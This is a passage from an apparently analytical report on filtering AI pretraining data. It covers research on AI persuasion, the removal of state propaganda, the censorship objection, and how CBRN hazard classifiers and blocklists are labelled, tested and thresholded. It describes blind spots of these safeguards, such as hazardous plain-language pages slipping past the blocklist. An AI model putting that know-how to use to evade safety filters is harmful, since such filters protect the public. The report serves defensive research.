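Pretraining clearly matters, because the computing figure reflects both a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. But bigger models are better at most things, and the researchers did not vary the subject of the pretraining text. Three of the later changes in the table (the newer version of GPT-4o, the choice among replies and the prompt for facts) also had larger effects than a tenfold increase in scale, though information about the user had a much smaller effect.

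Several of these results count against the idea that models learn persuasion from a special body of text. The closest the study came to adding such text was further training on persuasive conversations, which had no detectable effect. This tests filtering only indirectly, because the models had already been trained on much of the web. Choosing among replies worked much better, even though it only selected the best of what the answering model could already write.

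Models told to use moral reframing (fitting an argument to the listener's values) or deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's own experiences), two techniques that campaigners study, were less persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive. Removing manuals on these techniques from training data would therefore probably not make models much less persuasive.

Factual claims persuaded people most. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between the study's conditions. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A filter that removed only falsehoods would therefore leave the main source of persuasion in place.

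In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI models and skilled people persuaded 6,923 people in four experiments. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm managed 6.9 points. In a separate test with real money, people gave 21.3 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity after talking to an AI than after a neutral chat, compared with 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser.

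The debaters took a minute and a half to write each reply of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. The researchers therefore slowed some of the models and made them write replies of human length. They also gave 43 of the debaters eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. The slowed models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and their lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

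The slowed models had the same weights and training data as the fast ones. The fast models' advantage over experts therefore came from how much they could write in the time, which filtering the training data would not change. Even at human speed, though, the models were as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters, and that skill must have come from their training. A direct test would be to train two models, one of them without propaganda and persuasion manuals in its corpus, and repeat the experiment with both, but neither team did this.

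Until someone does, the most plausible explanation is that a model persuades by knowing a lot about a subject and writing clearly about it. This would fit the conjecture that filtering works for rare, precise knowledge and much less well for general skills. To make a model less persuasive about housing or immigration, a developer would have to remove facts about those subjects, which voters may need to make up their own minds.

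The harm that such a sacrifice would prevent is also uncertain. When the 2026 team contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect of talking to an AI had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants were paid to hold long conversations about politics, and few people may do so unpaid. But the participants could hardly tell when a model was giving them false information, and someone who talks to a chatbot every day may hear its arguments many times.

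### Removing a government's slant

Filtering has a better chance of changing which opinions a model repeats. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines six studies of how governments affect models through the text they publish. In one, models were more favourable towards governments when answering in the languages of countries with less media freedom. That result is only a correlation, so the researchers also ran training experiments. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in these experiments, further pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government.

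Some governments' supporters appear to be targeting AI models deliberately. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more for machines than for human readers. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the disinformation research group DFRLab, reported finding the network's content in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to build their training corpora. A filter that removed every document discussing the network would also remove DFRLab's warning about it.

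*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde filtered propaganda out of the training data for a 30-billion-parameter model covering 34 European languages. Tilde first removed websites on blocklists, including Russian outlets under EU sanctions and the Pravda network. The remaining Russian text still contained a lot of anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material, so Tilde sorted that text into 200 topics with a program that groups documents by shared words. It then deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents.

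The first step, the blocklist, selects pages by publisher, which outsiders can check. The second selects documents by subject, using a program that groups them by shared words and so cannot separate authors on opposite sides. An exiled Russian journalist's report on the war would use many of the same words as a state broadcaster's. Russian law already punishes favourable writing about homosexuality, so deleting the whole topic would also remove some of the little that gay Russians have managed to publish.

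Bergmanis and colleagues argued that the scale of Russian state manipulation justified special treatment of Russian text, and noted that most Russian-language web content is produced under Russian law. They have a point, because when the law silences one side, the remaining text will be unbalanced even if nobody adds propaganda. But the model's five main benchmarks cover grammar, reading comprehension and general knowledge, so they don't measure whether removing those topics made its answers about Russia fairer.

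Removing outlets also has a drawback, mainly for smaller languages. Li and colleagues searched a widely used web corpus for state media from 136 countries. State media made up well under 1% of English pages but 17.8% of Uyghur pages, and outlets under government control published 58.5% of the Uyghur state media pages. Removing those outlets would delete about a tenth of the corpus's Uyghur pages, and Uyghur already has very little text online.

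Filtering training data also does not control what text a model is given after training. When Li and colleagues gave models a country's state media as search results, the models' answers about territorial disputes moved towards that country's claims. A developer who removed those articles from the training corpus would also have to exclude them from the search results.

### The censorship objection

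Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers who develop ways to control models are also developing tools for censors. Of the methods they discuss, which include refusal training and output filters, they rate pretraining filters as the hardest to use but the deepest in effect. Safety researchers value that depth, but it would be equally useful to a government that wanted people to forget a massacre.

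The objection is particularly serious for political text. A refusal at least shows the user that something is being withheld, but a user of a filtered model may have no sign that anything is missing. Better classifiers also make censorship easier. A list of forbidden words can remove the name of an event, but a good classifier could remove a point of view, however it is worded.

Ball and Hackemann accept that people disagree about where legitimate control ends. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression and access to information, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision. They would let alignment research continue, but call for developers to disclose their methods and data at least to independent auditors, for tests that can detect suppressed information, and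 for enough competition that users can choose between models.

Ball and Hackemann also consider the reply that governments can censor without any of these methods, for instance by banning foreign models. This is true but not very reassuring, because a filter, unlike a ban, is invisible. Another reply is that courts in democracies would prevent abuse. Ball and Hackemann answer that this depends on a strong rule of law, and that in the United States the constitution may even protect a private company that slants its own model.

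A developer who removes nothing from a training corpus still passes on other people's decisions about what the public may read, because censorship has already shaped the corpus. Governments that control their media publish a great deal and silence their critics, and models learn from the result. Independent publishers are also withdrawing their work from web crawls. Li and colleagues found that controlled outlets' share of English state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, and that the sharp rise since 2024 came mostly from independent outlets blocking crawlers.

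This reply justifies a much narrower filter than one for "propaganda" or "misinformation". A developer could remove sites that a published investigation has shown to hide who runs them, and release the list so that anyone can challenge an entry. Labellers with opposite politics could apply this rule in the same way, because they would not have to judge whether an article is fair. Fact-checks, campaign manuals, historical propaganda in archives and openly labelled state media would stay in the corpus. The rule would miss new sites and copies of articles on other sites, and it would depend on which governments investigators chose to study.

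### Different authorities, different labels

Governments have begun to set political requirements for models, and their requirements conflict. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require a model's output to reflect "socialist core values" and prohibit content "harming the nation's image". Ball and Hackemann, drawing on press reports, write that Chinese companies respond by removing problematic material from training data and compiling lists of forbidden keywords, and that the Communist Party's main newspaper has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training. Regulators also reportedly expect each company to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 questions that its model must refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the party.

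On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order published in the Federal Register. It allows US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) explains truth-seeking as putting historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that biases models. The order applies only to government purchases. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), the order also says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market.

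The US order covers model outputs and does not require anyone to filter training data. It might even discourage political filtering. According to ETO AGORA's summary, *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs. A filter that removed articles for being anti-Western could arguably do that.

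The EU has banned several Russian state outlets from broadcasting or distributing their content in its territory since March 2022. Bergmanis and colleagues treated removing such outlets from their corpus as a legal obligation rather than an editorial choice, although they were training a model and the ban concerns broadcasting and distribution.

Under these rules, developers in different countries might make different decisions about an essay on the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, an article from a sanctioned Russian broadcaster and a company's guide to diversity training. A Chinese developer would probably remove the essay, and a Latvian one would remove the Russian article. An American developer with federal customers could keep all three, but would have a commercial reason to check that its model did not sound like the diversity guide. All three developers could report that they had filtered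 out harmful political content, and each could be accurate by local standards.

Labels can also change over time, even when they come from one source. Li and colleagues took their labels from State Media Monitor, a database that rates how far governments control their media. In 2025 it reclassified the U.S. Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, from independent to controlled. As a result, about 9 million English pages in the dataset changed category, including articles from years when the database would have rated their publisher independent. With the 2024 labels, a developer removing all government-controlled media would have kept those pages. With the 2025 labels, the same developer would have removed them along with pages from Russia's state broadcaster.

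## Getting labelled examples

A developer needs labelled examples to turn a definition into a filter. These are documents already marked as hazardous or harmless. The developer trains a classifier on some of them and tests it on others. The labels can come from experts, collections that researchers built for other purposes, or a language model that follows a written rule. A developer can also choose each label first and have a model write a document to match it.

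| Source of labels | Main cost | Typical error | Danger of the labelled set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Specialists' time | Disagreement over borderline cases | A list of the documents that specialists find most worrying |
| Existing collections | Almost nothing | Labels follow topic or origin instead of hazard | Public documents, but gathered in one place |
| Language model with a written rule | Computing, which adds up over a whole corpus | Reliance on surface features, with the same mistake repeated many times | An index to the hazardous documents in the corpus |
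| Synthetic documents | A little computing | Text unlike anything in the corpus | New hazardous text that did not exist before |

A developer has to guard a good set of hazardous examples, and guarding it makes it harder for outsiders to check the labels.

### Experts

Applying CBRN definitions takes scientific judgement, so specialists are the obvious people to do it, but they are expensive. Li and colleagues spent about $50 on each WMDP question. At that rate, labelling 10,000 documents would cost about $500,000.

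Specialists also disagree. Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, asked three people with at least 15 years' experience in biodefence or virology to judge whether the experiments in 22 papers on altered viruses counted as dangerous gain-of-function research under the seven outcomes in US policy. All three said yes to nine papers and no to six, and they split on the other seven. Their votes score about 0.57 on the scale used for propaganda labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

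That figure probably overstates how consistently evaluators would apply the definition. The votes were not independent, because the most experienced evaluator wrote an assessment first and the other two then recorded whether they agreed. The published table also appears to list one study twice, with a unanimous verdict in one row and a split vote in the other.

Some of the disagreement arose because the instructions didn't say whether to judge an experiment by its expected or actual results. In one split case, the experiment had not produced a more harmful virus, but the lead evaluator thought it should count because the researchers seemed to have expected one. Officials who fund research have to judge by expected results because there are no actual results yet, but someone labelling a published paper can see the actual results and needs to know which to use.

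A keyword search takes much less work but is a poor replacement. Godbold and colleagues found 20,099 papers with "gain of function" in the title or abstract. Most were about human genetics, only 145 seemed to concern dangerous research, and just 15 of those reported experiments that met the criteria. The search also missed most of the relevant work. Of 62 papers in which researchers had moved a disease-linked gene from one microbe into another, mostly in ways that met the definition, only 12 used the phrase.

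The team published its verdicts on all 22 papers, which were already public and make a short list. A list of several thousand would create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because it would save an attacker a lot of reading.

### Existing collections

Researchers have already sorted some documents for other purposes, and a developer can reuse their labels at almost no cost. WMDP's forget and retain sets are the main example in biology. The WMDP team gives the biology forget set only to researchers who apply for it, even though it consists of published papers. O'Brien and colleagues could be fairly open about their data and results because they filtered only for proxy knowledge.

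It is less clear that the forget sets contain the knowledge that WMDP's questions test. *SHRED* (2026), a paper on unlearning, checked whether any long word from each correct answer appeared in the forget set for that subject. It found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. The check was crude, since an answer with only short words could never match. Still, a developer who removed everything resembling the cybersecurity set might leave much of the tested knowledge in the corpus. Chemistry has no forget set to reuse. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) left the subject out because nobody had publicly released one.

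Labels can also be collected from websites with little effort. *RedSage* (2026), which presents a language model for cybersecurity, trained a classifier on forum posts and research papers, using the forums' own categories and tags as labels. It then ran the classifier over FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages, and found about 125 million documents on cybersecurity, less than 1% of the total. These labels show what a document is about, not whether it is hazardous, so a filter built from them would have the drawbacks of any subject-matter rule.

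*RedSage* used a classifier to find documents to keep, then trained a model on a selection of them. Anyone with a good classifier for hazardous biology could do the same, so a developer may need to protect the classifier as well as the labelled examples.

Collections also differ from the corpus in style. O'Brien and colleagues' list of biology terms had a precision of 58% when tested on WMDP's papers, which fell to 44% when they added ordinary web documents to the test.

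### What a written rule contains

A language model can label documents if a developer describes the categories in ordinary language. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls such a description a constitution. Its constitution lists what is forbidden and, at greater length, what is allowed. Anthropic's summary for general readers, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not. The constitution was written for classifiers that monitor conversations with Claude, but a rule for documents could have the same structure.

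The published rule covers chemical weapons.

| Part of the rule | Examples |
|---|---|
| Forbidden: weapons chemicals | Acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering any chemical on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Forbidden: evading controls | Getting round export controls or suppliers' checks for chemicals on Schedule 1 or 2 |
| Permitted: chemistry | School experiments, water treatment, soap making, very basic information about chemical weapons |
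| Permitted: other harmful subjects | Phishing, counterfeit money, hacking into a power grid |
| Permitted: harmless subjects outside chemistry | Gardening advice, access to a college laboratory, purification of natural gas, concentrating better at work |

Phishing is "permitted" only in the sense that this rule does not cover it. Without entries like this, a classifier might learn to flag anything sinister. Several harmless entries share words such as "purification" and "concentration" with the forbidden ones, so that the classifier cannot rely on vocabulary alone.

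The permitted list also helps the classifier catch harmful text. When Sharma and colleagues added training examples written from that list, robustness to attacks improved by more than 40%, although the training data already included harmless text. They think the extra examples clarified the boundary between harmful and harmless text for the classifier. If a classifier gives ordinary chemistry high scores, its developer has to raise the threshold to avoid false alarms, and more harmful text gets through.

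Rules can become very long. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a multilingual safety classifier whose written rule has 46 files, 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. Each of the 29 files on harmful subjects also describes harmless cases close to the boundary.

Adding detail to a weak definition does not fix it. The chemical rule relies on the treaty's schedules, so it has the same problem with unlisted compounds. A rule for web pages would also need to address questions that rarely come up in a short conversation, such as whether one dangerous paragraph makes a 200-page manual high-risk.

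### How well a model applies the rule

A capable model can label far more documents than experts can, but using one to label a whole corpus is still too expensive. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) wanted a corpus containing only what American children learn by the end of elementary school. They estimated that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, would cost about $46 million at the prices of Gemini Flash, one of Google's cheaper models. Instead, they had a model label part of it and trained much smaller classifiers on those labels. This is much cheaper, but the classifiers can learn the larger model's mistakes.

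Those mistakes tend to occur where applying the rule requires judgement. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) compared how models and people checked medical papers against a standard reporting checklist. They agreed completely on standard formatting items but less on complex questions of method, probably because the models relied on surface information. A model labelling biology papers could similarly detect that a paper names a dangerous virus but be wrong about whether its methods would help anyone make one.

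Expert writing is especially hard to classify. Sharma and colleagues trained chemical-weapons classifiers that wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general exam benchmark, but 26% of those in a benchmark written for experts. In a training corpus, the same weakness would lead classifiers to wrongly flag research papers and advanced textbooks.

Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, can hide such problems when the target is rare. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) describes an earlier test in which GPT-4 chose papers for medical reviews. The model classified 91% of the papers correctly but missed 24% of those that belonged in the reviews. A program that rejected every paper would also have had high accuracy, because most papers were irrelevant.

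Asking several models does not solve this. In the same test, the models agreed with one another almost perfectly (0.96). As *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) points out, models can fail in the same way, much as annotators who share a political view can. In that study, two models screened papers separately, and a person reviewed the papers they disagreed on. This saves human time, but nobody reviews the papers that both models got wrong.

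### Anthropic's experiment with synthetic labels

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic filtered CBRN text out of a training corpus and pretrained models from scratch on the rest. The researchers had no labelled documents for comparing classifiers, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. Its answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a public exam benchmark, served as the harmless documents. The harmful documents were answers to questions from the WMDP benchmark, written by a version of the model without the usual refusal training.

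This was quick and required no specialists. But each label depended on which benchmark the question came from, not on what the answer contained. A sound explanation of a gene-therapy method would count as harmful if the question came from WMDP. A developer who used truly hazardous questions would also have to keep the answers secure, because they might be clearer than anything on the web.

The researchers tried several ways of scoring a document.

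| Method | How it scores a document | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads the written rule and the document and decides whether the document breaks the rule | High |
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model, further trained on labelled examples, gives a score | Moderate |
| Holdout loss | Two language models try to predict the document, and the program compares their success | High |
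| FastText | A simple program adds up what it has learned about pairs of neighbouring words | Very low |
| Named entities | A program measures how densely the document uses names from a list of dangerous ones | Lowest |

The holdout-loss method uses an ordinary model and a "canary model" that specialises in harmful CBRN text. The researchers made canary models in two ways, by training a model further on harmful documents and by putting such documents in a model's prompt. A model's loss on a document is its average surprise at each token:

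L = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The method scores a document by the difference between the two losses:

score = L(ordinary model) − L(canary model)

Suppose the ordinary model gives the tokens of a weapons document a typical probability of 1 in 20, and the canary model gives them 1 in 10. The score is log 20 − log 10, or about 0.69, which is high. On a cookery page the probabilities might be 1 in 15 and 1 in 16, which gives a score slightly below zero. The subtraction is needed because any model predicts repetitive text well, including harmless legal notices. A likely weakness is that the canary model also gets better at predicting harmless papers in the same technical style.

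To compare the methods, Chen and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) and is high only when both are:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The prompted classifier did best on the synthetic documents, with an F1 of 0.96, compared with 0.94 for the small fine-tuned one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so the researchers used the fine-tuned classifier for that. They also tried supplementing it with the list of names and with the prompted classifier as a second step.

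They then pretrained pairs of models, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data, and tested both on WMDP. The list of names made no consistent difference. Adding the prompted classifier, which had the best test score, produced the worst filter. The model trained on that filtered data did slightly better on the CBRN questions than the model trained on unfiltered data.

Chen and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is distribution shift, where real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones they had tested the classifiers on. A tidy exam answer, for example, is very different from a scanned report or a long forum thread. The other is that harm is too nuanced to define in a simple prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn the distinctions from labelled examples.

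Both explanations are plausible, but neither fully accounts for a filtered model scoring higher than the unfiltered one. Letting hazardous documents through should at most bring a filtered model back up to the unfiltered level. The researchers replaced the removed documents with others from a larger pool to keep the paired training sets the same size, and some of the replacements may have contained relevant biology. The increase was small enough that it could also be due to chance.

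The final filter used the fine-tuned classifier alone. At the chosen threshold, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss in general knowledge, ordinary science, mathematics, code or prose. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because they measure from 25%, the score expected from guessing:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model's lead over guessing was about a third smaller than the unfiltered model's. Its raw score was 2.9 percentage points lower, a fall of 9%. Subtracting the chance score is reasonable, but it makes a small change look large when a model starts near chance. If the models guessed whenever they didn't know an answer, the unfiltered one knew about 12% of the answers and the filtered one about 8%.

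The researchers give a margin of 0.4 points on each score. If these margins are standard errors, the reduction could plausibly be between about 22% and 44%. The filter very probably had an effect, but the models had so little knowledge to begin with that the result is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a much more capable model.

### Testing on real documents

Before trusting a classifier's scores, a developer should test the classifier on documents from the actual corpus, labelled by people who cannot see the labels it assigned. At Anthropic, such a test might have revealed the prompted classifier's weakness before anyone pretrained a model with it. The researchers could also have rewritten the prompt and checked whether the errors went away, which would have helped them choose between their two explanations.

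Chen and colleagues read samples of the documents their filter flagged and found that the samples matched what they wanted to remove. This kind of check can reveal false alarms, but finding missed documents requires reading some that the filter let through.

Independent labels can also show that a classifier is more accurate than it first appears. For *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026), two reviewers relabelled 200 test documents without seeing the original labels or the model's answers. The model had disagreed with the original labels on 25 documents, and the reviewers decided the labels were wrong on 15 of them. The *LittleLearner* team ran its filter on 6,000 outside passages marked as too advanced, and about 150 got through. The researchers read those passages and found that only three contained ideas that were too advanced. The rest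 were mostly scraps of web formatting or text with no educational value.

People should label the documents before they look at the model's reasoning. In *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026), an expert who reviewed models' reasons for classifying a laboratory test decided that the models' classification was right and the expert's was wrong. In another case, the models found the relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion, which an expert who had read their reasoning first might have accepted. The study also suggests recording uncertainty in the database, which for a filter would mean having an "experts disagree" label as well as "hazardous" and "harmless".

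This work is worth the expense because errors in the labels carry through to the trained model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that deliberately flipping some of the labels made filtering substantially worse, and that classifiers for whole documents did not recover well from poor labels.

### Languages other than English

WMDP's questions and the web corpus that O'Brien and colleagues filtered are both in English. The cheapest way to get examples in another language is to translate English ones, and Sharma and colleagues used translation to vary their training data. But a classifier trained on translated American papers does not learn how Russian engineers write to one another, including their abbreviations and slang. Translation also creates another copy of the hazardous text that the developer must guard.

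A written rule is easier to apply across languages, at least in science, because a chemical synthesis is equally dangerous in any language. Rules for statements about voting work poorly in other countries because the truth of those statements depends on the country.

A model can also label documents originally written in the other language, with native speakers checking a sample. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) used this method to find medical text in German. Three people checked 100 documents, and the model had 92.0% precision and 90.3% recall. The task was much easier than judging hazard, since the checkers only had to decide whether a document was medical.

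The recall figure also depends on how the researchers chose the sample. They took 50 documents that the model had labelled medical and 50 that it had not. The scores imply that about 46 of the first group and 5 of the second were medical. If the model had labelled only 50 of every 1,000 documents medical, and a tenth of the other 950 were medical, as in the sample, it would have found 46 medical documents and missed 95, giving a recall of 33%. Five documents are too few to estimate that tenth well, so a developer would need to check many more of the documents that the model did not label medical.

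That checking has to happen in every language. Tilde's model covers 34 languages, so a modest test of 500 documents in each, with two readers per document, would take 34,000 readings by people who know both the language and the subject.

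## Building the filter and setting its threshold

A developer who has labelled examples needs a program that can apply them to a whole corpus. The best-documented one is the biology filter that O'Brien and colleagues built in 2025. Most of the team worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. By then, several large developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had published precise details of what they removed, how they found it or how they judged the result.

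The team had two sets of training data to filter. The main corpus contained about 410 million English web pages, or 500 billion tokens. The second set contained 89 million documents, or 50 billion tokens, for annealing, a final stage of training in which developers give a model more high-quality and specialised text. Half of the annealing tokens came from web pages and most of the rest from scientific papers, Wikipedia and sets of instructions with answers.

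The filter first flags documents that contain at least two technical terms from a blocklist, then uses a classifier to score only those documents. All other documents stay in the corpus without further checks.

### The blocklist

The team built the blocklist from 15,231 papers in WMDP's forget set. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B extracted from each paper scientific terms that rarely occur in ordinary writing, then judged whether each term, by itself, was relevant to biological risk. Finally, the team compared the forget papers with general biology papers and kept a term only if the forget papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences, which left 6,178 terms.

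Many of them are still very broad. A random sample of 100 includes "inactivated vaccine", "vertebrate cells", "bioinformatics" (the use of computers to analyse biological data) and "microcephaly" (a condition in which a baby's head is unusually small). The team had told the model to skip words that the COVID-19 pandemic had made common, such as "coronavirus", but the sample also contains "coronaviruses".

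The 40% rule partly explains this, because a term can pass even if most of its occurrences are in harmless papers. The rule also compares one set of research papers only with another, not with the rest of the web, so a term could appear in thousands of newspaper articles about sick children and still stay on the list.

Requiring two terms protects documents that mention a listed subject only in passing. A short article about a child with microcephaly would stay in the corpus unless it used another listed term. Long documents are more likely to contain two, so the blocklist would almost certainly flag a medical textbook. It flagged 8.42% of the main corpus and 9.36% of the annealing documents.

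Blocklists on other subjects can also catch text outside their subject. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used a hand-written list to find text about intelligent machines in conflict with people, with terms such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator". The goal was to catch all 230 labelled examples while removing less than 10% of the training data. The list mainly caught writing about science, software, ecology, the military and government.

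### What the blocklist's test scores measure

O'Brien's team tested the blocklist on labelled documents that it had not used to choose the terms.

| Test documents | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP's papers and rewritten versions of them | 58.28% | 98.02% |
| The same documents plus web pages | 44.02% | 98.21% |

The fall in precision comes from how the team chose the web pages, so it isn't evidence that the blocklist works less well on them. The blocklist had already flagged every web page in the test, and Llama 3.3 70B had then labelled each one hazardous or harmless. Every page labelled harmless therefore counted as a false alarm, and precision was simply the share of pages that Llama labelled hazardous.

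The published counts show the effect. In the first test, the blocklist caught about 9,590 hazardous documents and wrongly flagged about 6,860 harmless ones. The web pages added 1,027 hazardous documents and 6,637 harmless ones, all of them flagged:

precision = (9,590 + 1,027) / (9,590 + 1,027 + 6,860 + 6,637) ≈ 44%

This selection is a bigger problem for recall. The test could not include a hazardous web page that the blocklist had missed, so the 98% figure covers only WMDP's papers and their rewritten versions. The team had a language model turn papers into articles and lectures and told it to keep all the technical terminology, so the rewritten documents would trigger the blocklist about as easily as the originals.

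Nobody knows how many hazardous pages use plainer language and pass the blocklist. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the filter's accuracy on the real corpus because labelling enough documents would have been too much work. A hazardous page that passes the blocklist never reaches the classifier, so improving the classifier would not catch it.

### Precision when hazardous documents are rare

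Even if recall on the real corpus were 98%, the blocklist's precision would depend on how common hazardous documents are:

precision = recall × share of documents that are hazardous / share of documents flagged

The filter flags 8.42% of documents, or about 34.5 million. No one has measured the share that are hazardous, so the first column of this table contains assumptions.

| Assumed share hazardous | Hazardous documents caught | Hazardous documents missed | Harmless documents flagged | Precision |
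|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 40,000 | 800 | 34.5 million | 0.12% |
| 0.1% | 402,000 | 8,000 | 34.1 million | 1.2% |
| 1% | 4.0 million | 82,000 | 30.5 million | 12% |

In every row, at least 30 million of the flagged documents are harmless. A developer who removed everything the blocklist flagged would lose between 7 and 860 harmless documents for each hazardous one.

Llama's labels fit the bottom row best. It labeled about 11% of roughly 75,000 flagged web pages as hazardous. But the team had told it to label borderline text as hazardous and to lean toward that label for technical text about COVID. It was also screening for proxy knowledge, which is much more common than knowledge that would directly help someone make a weapon. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of how models refuse dangerous biology questions, describes the highest-risk topics as a "minute proportion" of biomedical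 and related knowledge. If a developer wanted to remove only those topics, even the top row might overstate precision.

### The classifier

The second stage is meant to recover harmless documents that the blocklist has flagged. It uses ModernBERT, which *Finally, a Replacement for BERT* (2024) introduced as a successor to BERT, a widely used language model from 2018. Models of this type learn by guessing hidden words in a text. They are small and take little compute to run, and developers often train them further to sort documents. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on 198,184 labelled examples.

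| Source of examples | Hazardous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and other texts from existing collections | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Rewritten versions | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Web pages that Llama had labelled | 6,485 | 53,051 |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 |

The dataset included rewritten versions of scientific papers because the same knowledge can appear in other kinds of text. A smaller Llama model rewrote each forget paper, and a sample of general biology papers, as a lecture, an exam and an article. The team kept all versions of a paper on the same side of the train-test split, so that the classifier could not do well on a test document just because it had trained on another version. Even with these added formats, only about one in ten of the hazardous examples was a real web page.

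The examples labeled harmless included WMDP's collection of texts on attacking software, which this filter was not meant to remove. A developer who wanted one classifier for both biology and cyberattacks would have to relabel those texts and retrain the classifier.

ModernBERT outperformed two older models in early tests, probably because it can process more text at once (up to 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words). The filter splits longer documents into chunks and removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. This makes sense if the aim is to keep a model from learning any dangerous passage, but longer documents have more chances to cause a false alarm.

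Suppose the classifier wrongly flags each harmless chunk with probability p, and errors on different chunks are independent. The chance of removing a harmless document with n chunks is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 2%, a one-chunk article has a 2% chance of removal and a 20-chunk book has a 33% chance. Errors within a real book would probably be correlated because its chapters cover similar subjects, so a cookery book would be less likely to be removed than this suggests, but a medical textbook might not be. Removing only the chunk that scored too high would keep the rest of the book, but the team did not test this.

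### What the filter cost

The whole pipeline added 0.83% to the computation used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations. Generating the rewritten documents took about half of that, and running the classifier over the two datasets took less than a third. The percentage would probably be lower for a larger model, because training would take more computation but filtering the same corpus would not.

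The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips, while training one model took about five days on 128 chips. If the team had all 80 chips reserved throughout, filtering used nearly a fifth as much chip time as training. The team could spread this chip time over several models, and a large developer could spread it over many more.

Running the classifier on every document would have taken at most about 3% of the computing needed for training, judging by how much it took to run on the flagged ones. The blocklist therefore saved little computing, and a developer worried about hazardous text in plain language could skip it. But the classifier would then judge more than ten times as many documents, most of them unlike the examples it had learned from, and could make many new mistakes.

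### Choosing the threshold

The team chose a threshold of 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the annealing documents. They also trained a model on data filtered at a threshold of 0.5.

| Rule for removal | Share of annealing documents removed | Number removed |
|---|---|---|
| Two blocklist terms, whatever the score | 9.36% | 8.3 million |
| Two blocklist terms and a score above 0.0105 | 4.96% | 4.4 million |
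| Two blocklist terms and a score above 0.5 | 2.02% | 1.8 million |

A threshold implies a judgement about which error is worse. Suppose the score p is the true probability that a document is hazardous. Let M be the cost of missing a hazardous document and H the cost of removing a harmless one. Removing the document is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × H

which is the same as

p > H / (H + M).

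A threshold of 0.5 implies that missing a hazardous document is as bad as losing a harmless one, while a threshold of 0.0105 implies that it is about 94 times as bad. O'Brien's team did not derive its threshold this way, and the scores may be poor estimates of probability. About a third of the training examples were hazardous, a much higher proportion than among the flagged web pages, which would tend to make the scores too high. The threshold would then imply an even stronger preference for removal.

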